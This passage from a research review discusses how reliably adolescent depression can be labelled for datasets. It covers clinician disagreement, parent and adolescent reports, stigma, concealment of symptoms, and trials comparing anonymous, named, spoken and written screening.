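Most of the 84.8% agreement comes from patients whom neither clinician considers depressed. The clinicians would agree on 78.9% of patients by chance, so kappa is (84.8 − 78.9) / (100 − 78.9), or 0.28. Of the 120 patients whom the first clinician diagnosed, the second would diagnose only 44, or 37%.

Regier and colleagues think much of the disagreement between clinicians comes from patients who have several disorders at once. One clinician might diagnose depression, anxiety, alcohol problems and post-traumatic stress disorder in the same patient, while another attributes all the symptoms to the trauma. Earlier field trials often excluded such patients. The DSM-5 trials included them, which makes their results more relevant to ordinary clinics. The DSM-5 had not changed the criteria for MDD, so the new manual doesn't explain the low agreement.

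Clinicians agree more when they have the same information. In *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) asked 1,038 doctors in 19 countries to each diagnose two of nine written cases. Two doctors reading the same case chose the same diagnosis about 55% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Of the doctors who read the one case of depression, 88% diagnosed it correctly, but that case came from a published casebook and was presumably clearer than most real cases. Depression was also a common wrong answer, given by 17% of the doctors who read a case of anxiety. Still, the contrast with the field trials suggests that part of the disagreement comes from differences in what each clinician asks and what the patient says that day.

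The PHQ-A agreed with interviewers' diagnoses about as well as two American clinicians agreed with each other. By the same formula, its kappa works out to about 0.33 in Nepal at a cut-off of 11 and 0.31 in Mozambique at a cut-off of 8. The samples were very different, so a gap of a few hundredths means little.

A PHQ-A label is probably also more stable than a routine diagnosis. The one-week retest in Mozambique implies a kappa of about 0.5 for the yes-or-no labels. However, this comparison favors the questionnaire, because the same person answers the same questions both times.

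### Parents and adolescents

Practice guidelines recommend that clinicians interview the parents as well as the adolescent, so a clinical label often combines two accounts. In *Depression and suicidal behavior in adolescents*, Lewis, Bertino and colleagues (2014) measured how much the two accounts differ, while recruiting Australian families for a trial of family-based treatments for depression. Interviewers telephoned 50 adolescents, with an average age of 15, and separately one parent of each, usually the mother. Both answered the KID-SCID questions about the adolescent's depressive symptoms.

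Of the 50 adolescents, 38 met the criteria for a major depressive episode by their own accounts and 29 by their parents' accounts. The published sensitivities and specificities imply that both accounts met the criteria in 25 cases, only the adolescent's in 13, only the parent's in 4, and neither in 8. The two accounts therefore agreed in 66% of cases, with a kappa of 0.26. Using the same interviews, a team would label 42 adolescents depressed if it accepted either account and 25 if it required both.

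The gap was also wide for thoughts of death and suicide. Among 34 pairs with answers to that item, 23 adolescents reported such thoughts or behavior, but only 13 of their parents did. Parents were asked whether the adolescent had *told* them or others about such thoughts, so a parent who had heard nothing could truthfully answer no.

Lewis and colleagues conclude that parents are less accurate than adolescents, which seems right for suicidal thoughts. Their evidence is partly circular for depression as a whole. Adolescents' answers to the Short Mood and Feelings Questionnaire agreed better with the adolescents' own interviews (kappa 0.34) than with their parents' interviews (kappa 0.17). But one would expect closer agreement whenever the same person supplies both sets of answers, whether or not the answers are true.

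A 1987 meta-analysis by Achenbach, McConaughy and Howell, cited by Lewis and colleagues, found similar disagreement across 119 studies of children's emotional and behavior problems. The average correlation was 0.59 between mothers' and fathers' reports, but only 0.25 between parents' and children's and 0.20 between teachers' and children's. Lewis and colleagues also cite a Hungarian study in which mothers who were depressed themselves reported more symptoms in their children. In another, of young people in custody, the adolescents reported more disorders, but parents more often said that a disorder impaired the adolescent's daily life. A diagnosis of MDD requires distress or impairment, so a clinician who speaks only to the adolescent may reach a different diagnosis from one who also speaks to a parent.

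### What adolescents choose to tell

A clinician can notice slow speech or a contradiction, which a form can't record. But the clinician learns about feelings of worthlessness and thoughts of death mainly from the adolescent. Teenagers also become more selective about what they tell others, which can mask depression, according to *Naïve Observers' Perceptions of Hospitalized and Community Adolescents' Depressive Symptoms* (Tironi, Rozenberg and colleagues, 2025).

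Suppose 100 pupils in a study are depressed, and 20 of them deny it both on the form and in the interview. The interviewer diagnoses the other 80, of whom 72 score above the cut-off. The study will report a sensitivity of 72 / 80, or 90%, but the questionnaire has identified only 72 of the 100 depressed pupils.

Tironi and colleagues tested how much of an adolescent's depression shows in conversation about something else. They studied 200 adolescents, half patients in a psychiatric hospital and half from local schools and community organizations. Each had filled in the Beck Depression Inventory and talked to an interviewer about their relationships with their parents. College students with no training in mental health then read transcripts of the adolescents' answers and filled in the Beck inventory as if they were the adolescent.

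Three readers rated each transcript. Their average rating correlated with the adolescents' own scores at 0.53 in one round and 0.58 in another with different readers, though a table in the same paper gives 0.33 for the later round. The readers' confidence was unrelated to how depressed the adolescents said they were.

These correlations probably overstate how well readers would do in an ordinary school. Half of the sample was in hospital and had much higher scores, and mixing such different groups raises a correlation. The readers also knew that some of the adolescents were hospital patients, and those patients used more words about hospital and mental health. More importantly for labels, the benchmark was the adolescents' own questionnaire. The study therefore shows that untrained readers can partly predict self-reported depression, but not that they can recognize an adolescent who hides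 their depression.

### Diagnoses in health records

Taking diagnoses from health records saves researchers the cost of interviews. But a record contains a diagnosis of depression only if the adolescent reached a clinician who recognized it. A missing diagnosis can mean that a clinician looked for depression and found none, or that nobody looked. Parents usually arrange the appointment, and in the Australian study, 13 of the 38 adolescents who met the criteria by their own account did not meet them by their parent's account.

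Suppose 100 of 1,000 adolescents have depression, 40 of those 100 have a diagnosis on record, and nobody else does. The record then gives the right label for 940 adolescents but misses 60 of the 100 with depression. A PHQ-A with the accuracy found in Nepal would miss only 10, but it would also label 261 adolescents without depression as depressed. The record is therefore more accurate overall but much worse at finding adolescents with depression.

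Even that example makes the records look better than they are, because it assumes every recorded diagnosis is right. According to *Diagnostic validity of the MINI-KID disorder classifications*, a Swedish study, clinicians in child psychiatry may settle on a diagnosis too early and end the interview before considering the alternatives.

### Depression as a matter of degree

If depression comes in degrees, as Shani and Stade argue, looking for the correct yes-or-no label may be a mistake, and a symptom score may be a better target than any diagnosis. The DSM-5 requires at least five of nine symptoms, including one of the two core ones, for a diagnosis of MDD, but an adolescent with four may be suffering nearly as much. These criteria also allow 227 different combinations of symptoms, and two people with MDD may have only one symptom in common.

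The field trials lend this view some support. Regier and colleagues expected psychiatry to move towards measures of degree, and noted that clinicians already adjust treatment to the severity of particular symptoms. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial on the results, reports that when adults rated their own depression twice, and when parents rated their children's twice, the two ratings agreed at above 0.6 on a scale similar to kappa, compared with 0.28 for clinicians' diagnoses. But young people rated themselves less consistently, and for several symptoms their agreement fell in the range the researchers called questionable.

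Other studies compare checklists directly with interviews. In *Comparing the reliability and validity of youth-reported checklists and standardized interviews*, Duncan, Wang and Boyle (2024) studied 325 people aged 12 to 18 in Ontario. They converted checklist scores for emotional and behavioral problems into yes-or-no classifications and compared these with classifications from interviews by lay interviewers. Average agreement was 0.586. It rose to 0.841 after a correction for the inconsistency of both methods, which implies that each method agreed with itself at only about 0.70. The methods performed equivalently in five of six tests of validity, and Duncan, Wang and Boyle recommend checklists as a cheaper substitute. *Problem checklists and standardized diagnostic interviews* also reports evidence of equivalence, based on assessments from 737 parents.

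However, Boyle, Duncan and colleagues note that studies in the 1990s found checklists and interviews equally valid even though the two methods identified only some of the same young people. Kasius (1997) compared the two and concluded that neither could replace the other and that researchers should combine them. The Ontario interviewers also followed a script, so that study doesn't show that a checklist can replace a clinician who asks their own follow-up questions.

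Scores seem well suited to measuring how severe someone's symptoms are, because they don't require clinicians to agree on a diagnostic boundary that may not exist. But an adolescent who hides symptoms gets too low a score as well as the wrong category. A high score also doesn't show whether the cause is depression, anxiety, grief or a physical illness, which a clinician must know before choosing a treatment.

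### Which label suits which use

A team needs clinical labels to claim that its model detects MDD, even though agreement between clinicians is low. The diagnosis depends on things a PHQ-9 total leaves out, such as impairment, other causes and past mania. Tracking or ranking symptoms doesn't require clinical labels.

| Label | What a positive label, or a high score, means | Suitable uses | Unsuitable uses |
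|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire score | The adolescent reported many symptoms | Comparing groups, following change over time, ranking adolescents for follow-up | Diagnosing a person, or estimating how many have MDD |
| Semi-structured interview | A clinician who could ask further questions judged that the criteria were met | Testing whether a model detects MDD, choosing patients for a treatment trial | Very large samples, because of the cost |
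| Fully structured interview | Answers to a fixed script met the criteria | Large surveys, and comparisons between surveys that used the same interview | Comparing rates with surveys that used another interview |
| Diagnosis in a health record | A clinician saw the adolescent and recorded depression | Planning services, predicting who will receive a diagnosis | Treating everyone without a diagnosis as not depressed |

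## Why would adolescents hide symptoms on a questionnaire?

A depressed adolescent can get a low score for two reasons. Some know that they feel hopeless or can't sleep but choose a milder answer. Others answer honestly but don't see anything wrong. The difference matters for improving the labels, because a promise of anonymity might persuade the first group to report their symptoms but won't help with the second.

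### Not recognizing depression

Pauli, Pasha and colleagues, in *The Influence of Beliefs About Causes of Depression on Perceived Stigma*, gave 1,984 Iranian adolescents aged 12 to 17 a short description of a character with depression. About half of them correctly named the problem. The other half could still score accurately on the PHQ-9, because it asks how often they have had symptoms such as feeling down or tired, not whether they have depression.

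A questionnaire score is less accurate when an adolescent dismisses a symptom. *Blueprint for destigmatizing depression and increasing openness to treatment among adolescents* (2024) interviewed 20 Americans aged 15 to 18, half of whom reported current or past depression. Some thought of depression as "a passing cloud" that might clear without help. Others said their parents saw no reason for them to be depressed, since the teenagers had easier lives than the parents did. A teenager who accepts that view may blame weeks of low mood on laziness or ingratitude and mark "several days". Stigma can therefore make adolescents worse at recognizing symptoms as well as less willing to report them, and they may not know which is happening.

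Some adolescents misread the question. Radovic, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Perceived Facilitators of and Barriers to Implementation of a Decision Support Tool*, spoke to staff at two pediatric practices in the United States. One staff member doubted that young patients understood the depression questions. In Danzo, Abler and colleagues (2026), *Understanding adolescents' perspectives on suicide risk screening in primary care*, a patient pointed out that a question about "hurting yourself" could refer to self-harm or to suicide, which are very different things to admit.

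### Reasons for choosing a milder answer

Psychologists distinguish three kinds of stigma. *Personal stigma* is a person's own negative view of people with depression, *perceived stigma* is the negative view they think others hold, and *self-stigma* occurs when someone with depression applies these views to themselves. Perceived stigma gives adolescents a reason to hide symptoms from other people, and self-stigma makes symptoms painful to admit even in private.

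The adolescents in *Blueprint for destigmatizing depression and increasing openness to treatment among adolescents* expected contempt from their peers. They said that others call depressed people lazy or avoid them as if depression were contagious. One also said that because many teenagers now talk openly about mental illness, those who really are suffering may keep quiet to avoid being accused of seeking attention or joining a trend.

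These worries matter most when classmates are close by. In focus groups for *Better Design, Better Engagement, Better Data*, a participant imagined a boy at a shared table choosing to stay anonymous and his classmates asking what he had to hide. For *Children and young people's experiences of completing mental health and wellbeing measures*, Demkowicz, Ashworth and colleagues (2020) interviewed 133 pupils aged 8 to 16 who had filled in such forms in classrooms in England. Anonymity was one of the six main themes, even though the researchers had told the pupils that their parents and teachers would not see the answers.

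Some adolescents hide symptoms to avoid treatment. Radovic and colleagues interviewed 11 adolescents, one of whom had rated their mood as 3 or 4 out of 10 when it was really about 1, because they didn't want to be treated. A patient in the study by Danzo and colleagues feared that honest answers would lead to being sent away or forced into treatment.

Many adolescents are afraid that their parents will find out. Patients told Danzo and colleagues that a parent often sat beside them in the waiting room while they filled in the form, and that they didn't know what a doctor would have to pass on. Some feared punishment, but one patient toned down the answer on suicide to avoid making their parents sad.

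These interviews explain why adolescents hide symptoms, but not how many do, because adolescents who had hidden everything could not have entered either study. Radovic and colleagues recruited only adolescents who had screened positive for depression or suicidal behavior. Danzo and colleagues interviewed 20 patients with a history of suicidal thoughts or behavior, and those under 18 needed a parent's permission.

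### Does stigma predict lower symptom scores?

If stigma makes adolescents hide symptoms, those with more stigma should report fewer symptoms, other things being equal. In *Stigmatizing Beliefs and Attitudes to Depression in Adolescent School Students*, Martínez, Crockett and colleagues (2020) surveyed 2,971 pupils in Santiago, Chile, and Medellín, Colombia. The pupils completed the PHQ-9 and the personal part of the Depression Stigma Scale, which has nine statements rated from 0 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree).

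The pupils agreed most with the prejudice that people with depression could snap out of it if they wanted. Agreement averaged 3.0 in Chile and 2.9 in Colombia, compared with 1.0 and 1.5 for the statement that it is best to avoid people with depression. A pupil who sees depression as a matter of willpower may feel that marking "nearly every day" for low mood is admitting to a failure of character.

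Calear, Griffiths and Christensen, in *Personal and perceived depression stigma in Australian adolescents*, used both parts of the scale with 1,375 Australians aged 12 to 17. Personal stigma averaged 14.5 out of 36 and perceived stigma 20.5. The item averages for Chile and Colombia add up to 16.1 and 18.1 for personal stigma, although translation differences make comparisons between countries rough. The Australian adolescents rated other people as more prejudiced than themselves. They may have misjudged other people or given polite answers about their own views.

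Neither study gives much support to the idea that stigma lowers symptom scores. In Chile, PHQ-9 scores were unrelated to personal stigma after Martínez and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and other factors. In Colombia, pupils with more stigma did report fewer symptoms, but the correlation was weak (−0.16). Concealment could explain this correlation, but so could a tendency for pupils who have been depressed to judge others less harshly, and a survey taken at a single time can't separate the two.

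Other results point the opposite way. Among the Australian adolescents, those with more perceived stigma reported more anxiety. Griffiths, Christensen and Jorm (2008), in *Predictors of depression stigma*, found that adults with more personal stigma reported more distress. *Validity, reliability and cut-offs of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9*, a study of people with epilepsy in Rwanda, argues that patients under-report and mentions research on Turkish patients in which stigma accounted for 26.2% of the variance in depression scores. But a share of variance doesn't show whether people with more stigma scored higher or lower.

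These results don't rule out an effect of stigma on answers, because stigma could both worsen symptoms and lead adolescents to hide them, and the two effects could cancel out. For example, if strong self-stigma adds three points to a girl's true PHQ-9 score by making her feel worse, but also leads her to hide three points, her recorded score would be the same as if she had no self-stigma. Adolescents who want to give acceptable answers could also hide the effect by denying prejudice on one form and symptoms on the other.

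The scale may also be a poor measure of whether pupils would hide depression. One of its nine statements is "If I had depression I would not tell anyone", and answers averaged 1.8 in Chile and 2.1 in Colombia, close to the midpoint. In Chile these answers had almost no correlation with answers to the other eight statements (0.03), so pupils who looked down on people with depression were hardly more likely than others to say they would hide their own. Martínez and colleagues dropped the statement from the version of the scale they compared with PHQ-9 scores.

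There is stronger evidence that stigma and secrecy keep adolescents from seeking help. Martínez and colleagues cite several reviews that list stigma among the main barriers. The University of Oxford reports that 13% of the more than 20,000 adolescents in a 2023 survey of English pupils had wanted mental health support but not received it. Half of that group said one reason was that they did not want their parents to know. But an adolescent who avoids a counselor may still answer an anonymous form honestly, so this evidence can't show that questionnaire scores are too low.

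### What pupils say about their own honesty

The last page of the same survey, called OxWell, also listed five worries about privacy and the use of data for pupils to tick. *Are Adolescents Sensitive About Sensitive Data?* (Soneson, Fazel and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the responses of 17,729 pupils aged about 11 to 18. Although the survey collected no identifying information, 46.0% of pupils ticked at least one worry. The most common was that an adult at school would see their answers (31.1%), and 21.4% did not believe that the survey was confidential.

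Pupils then said whether each worry they had ticked had prevented them from answering "100% accurately". Of the pupils with a worry, 29.2% said yes at least once, which is 13% of the whole sample. Counting "prefer not to say" as a yes raises the share of the whole sample to 21%.

Worry and inaccuracy didn't always go together. Girls' odds of having a worry were about 2.5 times boys' odds, but worried girls were no more likely than worried boys to say the worry had affected their answers. For White pupils aged 11 to 14, the published model implies that about 16% of girls and 9% of boys would report an inaccuracy. In Chile, boys had more personal stigma than girls, so the pupils with the harshest views of depression are not necessarily the ones most worried about who will read their answers.

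Pupils with privacy worries scored higher for depression and anxiety than other pupils. But among pupils with the same worry, those who admitted answering inaccurately scored about the same as those who did not. The inaccuracies may have been small, or may have concerned other questions, such as those on abuse at home. Or the pupils who admitted them may have been more depressed but understated their symptoms, which lowered their scores to the level of the others. Some may even have exaggerated to get help. Soneson and colleagues could not tell, because they did not ask which answers were inaccurate or in which direction.

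Among worried pupils, those who admitted inaccuracies were generally more likely to leave at least one question blank on the sensitive forms, with odds between 1.5 and 3.4 times those of the others. A team that deletes incomplete forms before training a model will therefore lose some of the most guarded pupils.

The 13% is probably too low. About 11,500 pupils who started the survey did not reach the last page, some because the lesson ended. Another 5,000 or so did not consent or barely took part. The survey also never asked pupils with none of the five worries whether they had answered accurately. And someone who hides symptoms may not admit it on the next screen.

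*Identification Matters* (Palmer, Patterson and Tuomainen, 2026) surveyed 12,377 pupils in and around Birmingham who had just completed a well-being questionnaire after being told that nobody could identify them. It asked whether they would change their answers if these carried their name and went to school staff, their parents, or an outside professional. Pupils who said yes then chose one of four options: they would be more honest, less honest, less inclined to take part, or they weren't sure. The table shows the share who said they would be less honest or less inclined to take part.

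| Who would see the answers | Primary pupils (8–10) | Secondary pupils (11–17) | Odds ratio, secondary pupils below the well-being benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| School staff | 7.2% | 19.3% | 3.08 |
| Parents or guardians | 5.5% | 19.3% | 3.35 |
| Outside professional | 5.6% | 14.1% | 2.92 |
| At least one of these | 12.7% | 28.4% | |

Older pupils were much more guarded, and they minded least if an outside professional saw their answers. More of them said they would answer less honestly (8.1% to 12.6%, depending on who would see the answers) than said they would be less likely to take part (6.7% to 7.4%).

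The 39% of secondary pupils who scored below the benchmark of 44 on the well-being scale have a higher risk of depression. Ignoring the other factors in the statistical model, their odds ratio of 3.35 implies that about 31% of these pupils would be less honest or less willing to take part if their parents could see the answers, compared with about 12% of the others. This is the most important result for labels, because the pupils who most need to be identified are the most likely to hold back.

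Hiding symptoms could change the labels in a dataset. Suppose a school has 1,000 pupils, 100 of them depressed, and the PHQ-A is as accurate there as it was in Nepal. The form would then give a positive label to 90 of the depressed pupils and 261 of the others. Now suppose that three in ten of those 90 pupils, and one in ten of those 261, tone down their answers enough to fall below the cut-off.

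| | Before anyone tones down | After |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed pupils with a positive label | 90 | 63 |
| Other pupils with a positive label | 261 | 235 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 63% |
| Specificity | 71% | 74% |
| Positive predictive value | 26% | 21% |

Specificity rises slightly because some pupils who are not depressed hide symptoms that would have wrongly labelled them as depressed. The harm is almost entirely to the depressed pupils, 27 of whom now have a negative label and look the same in the data as pupils who are well.

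The real figures could be smaller or larger. Palmer and colleagues asked pupils what they would do, and people don't always do what they predict. Even pupils who did become less honest might lower their scores by only a point or two and stay above the cut-off. But pupils who had already softened their answers might have reported no further change, and only 40% of the eligible secondary pupils took part. The questionnaire also asked about positive feelings, and Palmer and colleagues suspect that pupils would be more guarded about symptoms.

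Anonymous questionnaires would avoid some of this concealment. But a school or clinic must know who pupils are to help them individually, so a model trained on its screening results learns from answers given without anonymity, which pupils say they dislike.

### Suicidal thoughts that adolescents keep to themselves

Reporting suicidal thoughts has more serious consequences for an adolescent than reporting any other symptom. *Exploring Adolescent Experiences with Disclosing Self-Injurious Thoughts and Behaviors Across Settings* (Fox, Bettis and colleagues, 2021) used Instagram advertisements to recruit up to 1,495 Americans aged 13 to 17 who had received mental health treatment and had a history of self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Of those who had thought about suicide, 22% had never told anyone.

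Asking directly helped, but between 17% and 36% still had not told a therapist or other mental health professional when asked, depending on whether the question was about self-harm, suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt. For pediatricians, the range was 20% to 45%. The most common reason, with both kinds of clinician, was fear that the clinician would tell the adolescent's parents.

Many had experience to support that fear. Nearly half said a mental health professional had told their parents without permission or made them tell their parents. Adolescents with only this kind of experience were the most likely to say they had since hidden things from a therapist or lied to one.

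Spears, Shin and Cha (2025), in *Characterizing Silence*, asked 154 American adolescents why they had not confided in a particular person close to them. The adolescents rated each reason from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely).

| Reason for not telling | Average rating |
|---|---|
| I did not want to worry them | 3.17 |
| I was worried they would think of me differently | 2.63 |
| I did not want to seem unstable | 2.61 |
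| I was afraid they would judge me | 2.53 |
| I did not want to seem weak | 2.36 |
| I was afraid of being hospitalized | 1.86 |
| I was afraid of being forced into treatment | 1.76 |

Hospital and treatment may come last as reasons because the ratings are about family and friends. In the study by Fox and colleagues, fear of being hospitalized was among the five most common reasons for not being honest with clinicians. An adolescent may therefore hide the same thought for one reason at home and another at the doctor's.

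In Spears and colleagues' sample, 43 adolescents (28%) had told none of their family or friends. The researchers had left out 30 who had told everyone. Including them would lower the share to 23%, close to the 22% that Fox and colleagues found. The 43 reported more frequent suicidal thoughts than those who had told someone. As with the pupils in Birmingham, secrecy was more common among those who were worse off, but this comparison involves few people, and not telling anyone may itself make the thoughts more frequent.

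Both samples consisted mostly of girls who had responded to advertisements about therapy or suicidal thoughts, so the percentages may not apply to adolescents in general.

On the PHQ-9, only the ninth item asks about thoughts of death or self-harm, and it adds at most 3 points to the total. Maya, the fictional 15-year-old, scored 11 after marking "not at all" on this item. If she had been hiding daily thoughts of this kind, her true total would have been 14 and her label would still have been positive. Hiding only suicidal thoughts changes a yes-or-no depression label only when the other items total 7, 8 or 9. It has a far greater effect on a model trained to predict the ninth item. Danzo and colleagues cite a study of adults in which a quarter of the patients who attempted suicide about a week after completing a PHQ-9 had answered "not at all" to that item. Some of them may have had no such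 thoughts the day they completed the questionnaire.

The adolescents in these two surveys told researchers, on a confidential or anonymous form, what they had kept from their parents and doctors, which is a reason to trust anonymous questionnaires more than answers given in a clinic. However, the surveys miss adolescents who also hid their suicidal thoughts from the researchers. None of these studies, on suicidal thoughts, privacy or stigma, observed whether the same adolescents' scores changed when the reason to hide was removed. They recorded adolescents' worries, their intentions and what they had kept to themselves in the past. Measuring the effect on scores requires experiments that vary who will see the answers or how people give them.

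## How much under-reporting do experiments and records show?

Some researchers measure under-reporting by changing how people answer, or what they are promised, and checking whether scores change. Others compare the answers with another source, such as prescription records. In trials with adolescents, writing a name on the form barely changed average depression scores, although many pupils say they would answer differently if they could be identified. Asking the questions aloud instead of on paper changes scores much more.

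### Names on the form

In an *anonymous* survey, nobody can connect the answers to a person. In a *confidential* survey, the researchers can, but they promise not to tell anyone else.

*Self-report in Youth Health Monitoring* (van de Looij-Jansen, 2010) describes a trial that compared questionnaires with and without pupils' names. It involved 704 pupils, most of them 16 or 17, in seven Rotterdam secondary schools. A computer assigned whole classes at random. In 19 classes, the questionnaires carried names, but school nurses promised that teachers, parents and police would never see the answers, and pupils sealed their forms in blank envelopes. The other 20 classes filled in forms without names.

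In *Effects of Anonymity versus Examinee Name on a Measure of Depressive Symptoms* (2022), Merino-Soto, Copez-Lonzoy and colleagues randomly assigned the classes of 189 pupils in Lima, aged 11 to 17, to complete a ten-item depression inventory either anonymously or with their names on it.

The third trial tested university students, not adolescents. In *Does the management of personal integrity information lead to differing participation rates*, Andersson, Bendtsen and colleagues (2021) emailed students at two Swedish universities a link to an online mental health survey. In the invitation, they told one group that the answers were anonymous and a second group that a code linked the answers to personal information. They told a third group about the code and also that they would collect records of the students' studies.

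| Trial | Measure | Anonymous | Named or confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam, boys | General mental health, 0–12, higher is worse | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Rotterdam, girls | The same | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Lima | Depressive symptoms, 0–20 | 2.98 | 2.90 |
| Sweden | Ever had depression, by survey screen | 59.7% | 53.7%, or 55.4% with study records |

In Rotterdam, putting pupils' names on the questionnaire made no significant difference to their mental health scores or reports of suicidal thoughts. Across the whole questionnaire, 10 of 93 tests found a significant difference, and chance alone would produce about five. Several of the ten concerned rule-breaking. For instance, boys reported less aggressive behavior when their names were on the form. Named pupils also rated their general health slightly worse, the opposite of what under-reporting would produce.

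The Rotterdam groups were not well matched. In the anonymous classes, 76% of pupils were in general secondary education, compared with 28% in the named classes. The rest were in the pre-university track. Van de Looij-Jansen adjusted for this, but an adjustment can't remove every difference between pupils in the two tracks.

Merino-Soto and colleagues conclude that asking pupils for their names had only a trivial effect, but 189 pupils are too few to show that. Within the margin of error, named pupils could have scored anywhere from 0.6 points higher to 0.8 points lower than anonymous pupils. The average score was about 3, so asking for names could have reduced reported symptoms by a quarter without the trial detecting it. The true margin is wider, because pupils in the same class tend to resemble each other.

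The Swedish trial gives the best evidence that people report less depression when a questionnaire is confidential rather than anonymous, but that evidence is weak. The odds of screening positive were 22% lower in the confidential group than in the anonymous one, with a confidence interval from 1% to 39% lower. The group whose study records the researchers would also collect gave up the most privacy, yet it reported slightly more depression than the other confidential group. The trial found no clear difference in seven other conditions, including anxiety and self-harm. It made 24 comparisons in total, so chance alone would produce about one result at this level of significance.

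Part of the Swedish gap may also come from who took part. Among students who opened the study page, 79.3% of the anonymous group and 73.4% of the confidential group agreed to participate. If the extra students who joined only when the survey was anonymous were all depressed, and everyone answered honestly, the anonymous group's rate would be about 57%, compared with the confidential group's 53.7%. So depressed students declining the confidential survey could explain at most a little over half of the six-point gap. Only 1,224 of the 15,778 invited students completed the questionnaire, so the sample was already unusual.

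Andersson and colleagues list 14 earlier studies in which anonymous questionnaires gave better data and 10 in which confidentiality did no harm. Many of these studies asked about drugs, alcohol or abuse instead of depression. The tally is also crude, because two studies with similarly mixed results are on opposite lists. One on the first list found that identifiable pupils reported less cocaine use, but found no effect for alcohol. According to van de Looij-Jansen, one on the second list found an effect for stealing and for cheating in exams, but none for marijuana.

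### Spoken, written and typed answers

*Comparison of Adolescent Depression Screening Using Orally Administered Versus Written Self-Report Scores* (Batra, Tuan and colleagues, 2025) uses screening data from a pediatric clinic in Pennsylvania. At each check-up, patients aged 12 to 18 filled in the PHQ-A on paper, and a nurse also asked them the two questions of the PHQ-2. The researchers compared the patients' answers to the nurse with their answers to the first two questions on the paper form, using the PHQ-2's cut-off of 3 for both.

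Over 3,380 visits, 232 written screens (6.8%) were positive, compared with 66 spoken ones (2.0%). The spoken screen was therefore negative in at least 166 (72%) of the 232 adolescent visits with a positive written screen. The written score was higher in 22.6% of visits, and the spoken score was higher in 1.5%. Because each patient gave both answers during the same visit, a real change in mood can't explain the gap.

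Privacy may not explain all of the difference either. The written question on low mood also mentioned feeling irritable or hopeless, and the nurses' version did not. Batra and colleagues could not check whether a parent was watching or whether nurses read the questions as written. A hurried nurse might ask "not feeling down, are you?", which encourages patients to say no. Patients usually completed the paper form first and may have given the nurse a shorter version of what they had just written.

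For anyone building a dataset from clinic records, the size of this difference matters more than its cause. A column of PHQ-2 scores may mix spoken and written answers without labeling them, and in this clinic the choice between the two formats changed the number of positive labels by a factor of 3.5.

A randomized trial in rural Zimbabwe also found a large effect of this kind. *Difference in prevalence of common mental disorder as measured using four questionnaire delivery methods* (Langhaug, Cheung and colleagues, 2009) assigned 1,495 young people with a median age of 18 to one of four ways of answering the same 14 questions. The questions covered common mental disorders in general, not only depression.

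| How participants answered | Share with a probable disorder |
|---|---|
| To an interviewer | 41.5% |
| On paper, with recorded questions | 48.6% |
| On paper | 52.3% |
| On a computer, with recorded questions | 63.6% |

Missing answers can't explain the 22-point gap between the interviewer and computer groups, because only 1.6% of participants in those groups failed to complete the questions, compared with 12.3% of those given paper forms. Participants also said it was hard to answer honestly in front of an interviewer.

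Privacy can't be the whole explanation, because young people who listened to recorded questions and marked a paper form also had privacy, and their rate was 15 points lower than the computer group's. Some participants may have pressed the wrong key or taken a machine's questions more seriously. Langhaug and colleagues had no clinical assessments, so they could not tell which rate was closest to the truth.

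Pupils don't always report more symptoms on a computer. In a second Rotterdam trial, van de Looij-Jansen randomly assigned the classes of 532 pupils, mostly aged 14 to 15, to answer on paper or on a website. Pupils reported slightly more emotional symptoms on paper, and the two groups felt equally sure of their privacy. Neither version was anonymous, and the school nurse could see the answers to both. Together with the Zimbabwean result, this suggests that having a person listen affects reporting more than the choice between paper and screen.

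The NHANES survey switched from interviewers to computers. If American teenagers' answers changed even half as much as the young Zimbabweans' did, the switch would account for a noticeable part of the later rise in PHQ-9 scores.

### Disguised questions and real consequences

The purpose of a depression inventory is obvious, which makes it easier for people to hide their symptoms. In an experiment with 238 adults from the general community, researchers disguised the purpose of the Beck Depression Inventory-II for some participants. Both men and women reported significantly more core depressive symptoms on the disguised version. The researchers had expected the effect mainly in men, because earlier work suggested that men play down their symptoms more. No similar experiment with adolescents seems to exist.

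Under-reporting is greater when an honest answer can have bad consequences for the respondent. American soldiers returning from deployment complete a health assessment that carries their names and can lead to treatment. Fox News' *Mental health tests don't catch all troubled troops* reports a study in which soldiers also answered the screening questions anonymously. On the anonymous version, two to four times as many admitted to mental health problems and to needing help. Most 14-year-olds don't share soldiers' worries about their careers, but a teenager who fears that a form will lead to a call home faces a similar choice about whether to answer honestly.

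*Using The Case-Study Methodology to Teach Ethics to Public Health Students* describes the one example from young people, a long-running trial in which a small number of participants answered yes to a question about suicidal thoughts. The ethics boards decided that the researchers had to break confidentiality in such cases, and the team rewrote the consent form to say so. Significantly fewer participants then reported suicidal thoughts. The earlier and later participants were not randomly assigned, so they may have differed in other ways. But the new form, unlike those in Lima and Rotterdam, stated a specific consequence.

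### Checks against records and other people

Changing the conditions can show that people answer differently, but not which answer is true. For that, researchers need some independent record.

*Mental Health Stigma* (Bharadwaj, Pai and Suziedelyte, 2015) compared survey answers from Australians aged 45 and over with government prescription records. Of the people whose records pointed to depression, about 36% did not report the diagnosis and 20% did not report taking the medicine. For heart disease and diabetes, the shares were 17% for the diagnosis and 14% for the medicine. People forget illnesses and misunderstand questions, so the figures for physical illness serve as a rough baseline for ordinary error. Under-reporting of depression exceeded that baseline by 19 percentage points for the diagnosis and 6 for the medicine.

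Several checks support stigma as the cause. A patient treated for both heart disease and depression was much more likely to leave out the depression than the heart disease. The gap also remained when Bharadwaj and colleagues compared patients of the same doctor, so differences in how well doctors explain diagnoses don't account for it. Doctors sometimes prescribe antidepressants for other conditions, but the researchers judged this very unlikely to explain the result.

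These findings don't transfer directly to adolescents. Men and older people hid more, so adolescents might hide less. Reporting a diagnosis also differs from rating symptoms. Someone who won't tick "depression" on a list of illnesses may still admit to sleeping badly.

Two other studies also looked at adults. Nevin (2009) compared the health questionnaires of 15,195 American service members deployed to Afghanistan with their recent mental health diagnoses and found the answers had low validity. *A comparison of self-report and clinical diagnostic interviews for depression* (2000) compared a fully structured interview with a clinician's interview in Baltimore. They agreed best when both looked for a broad depressive syndrome rather than a full diagnosis, but even then the structured interview detected only about 55% of the cases that clinicians found. The errors were more often under-reporting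 than over-reporting, though some may be the clinicians', since clinicians don't agree well with each other either.

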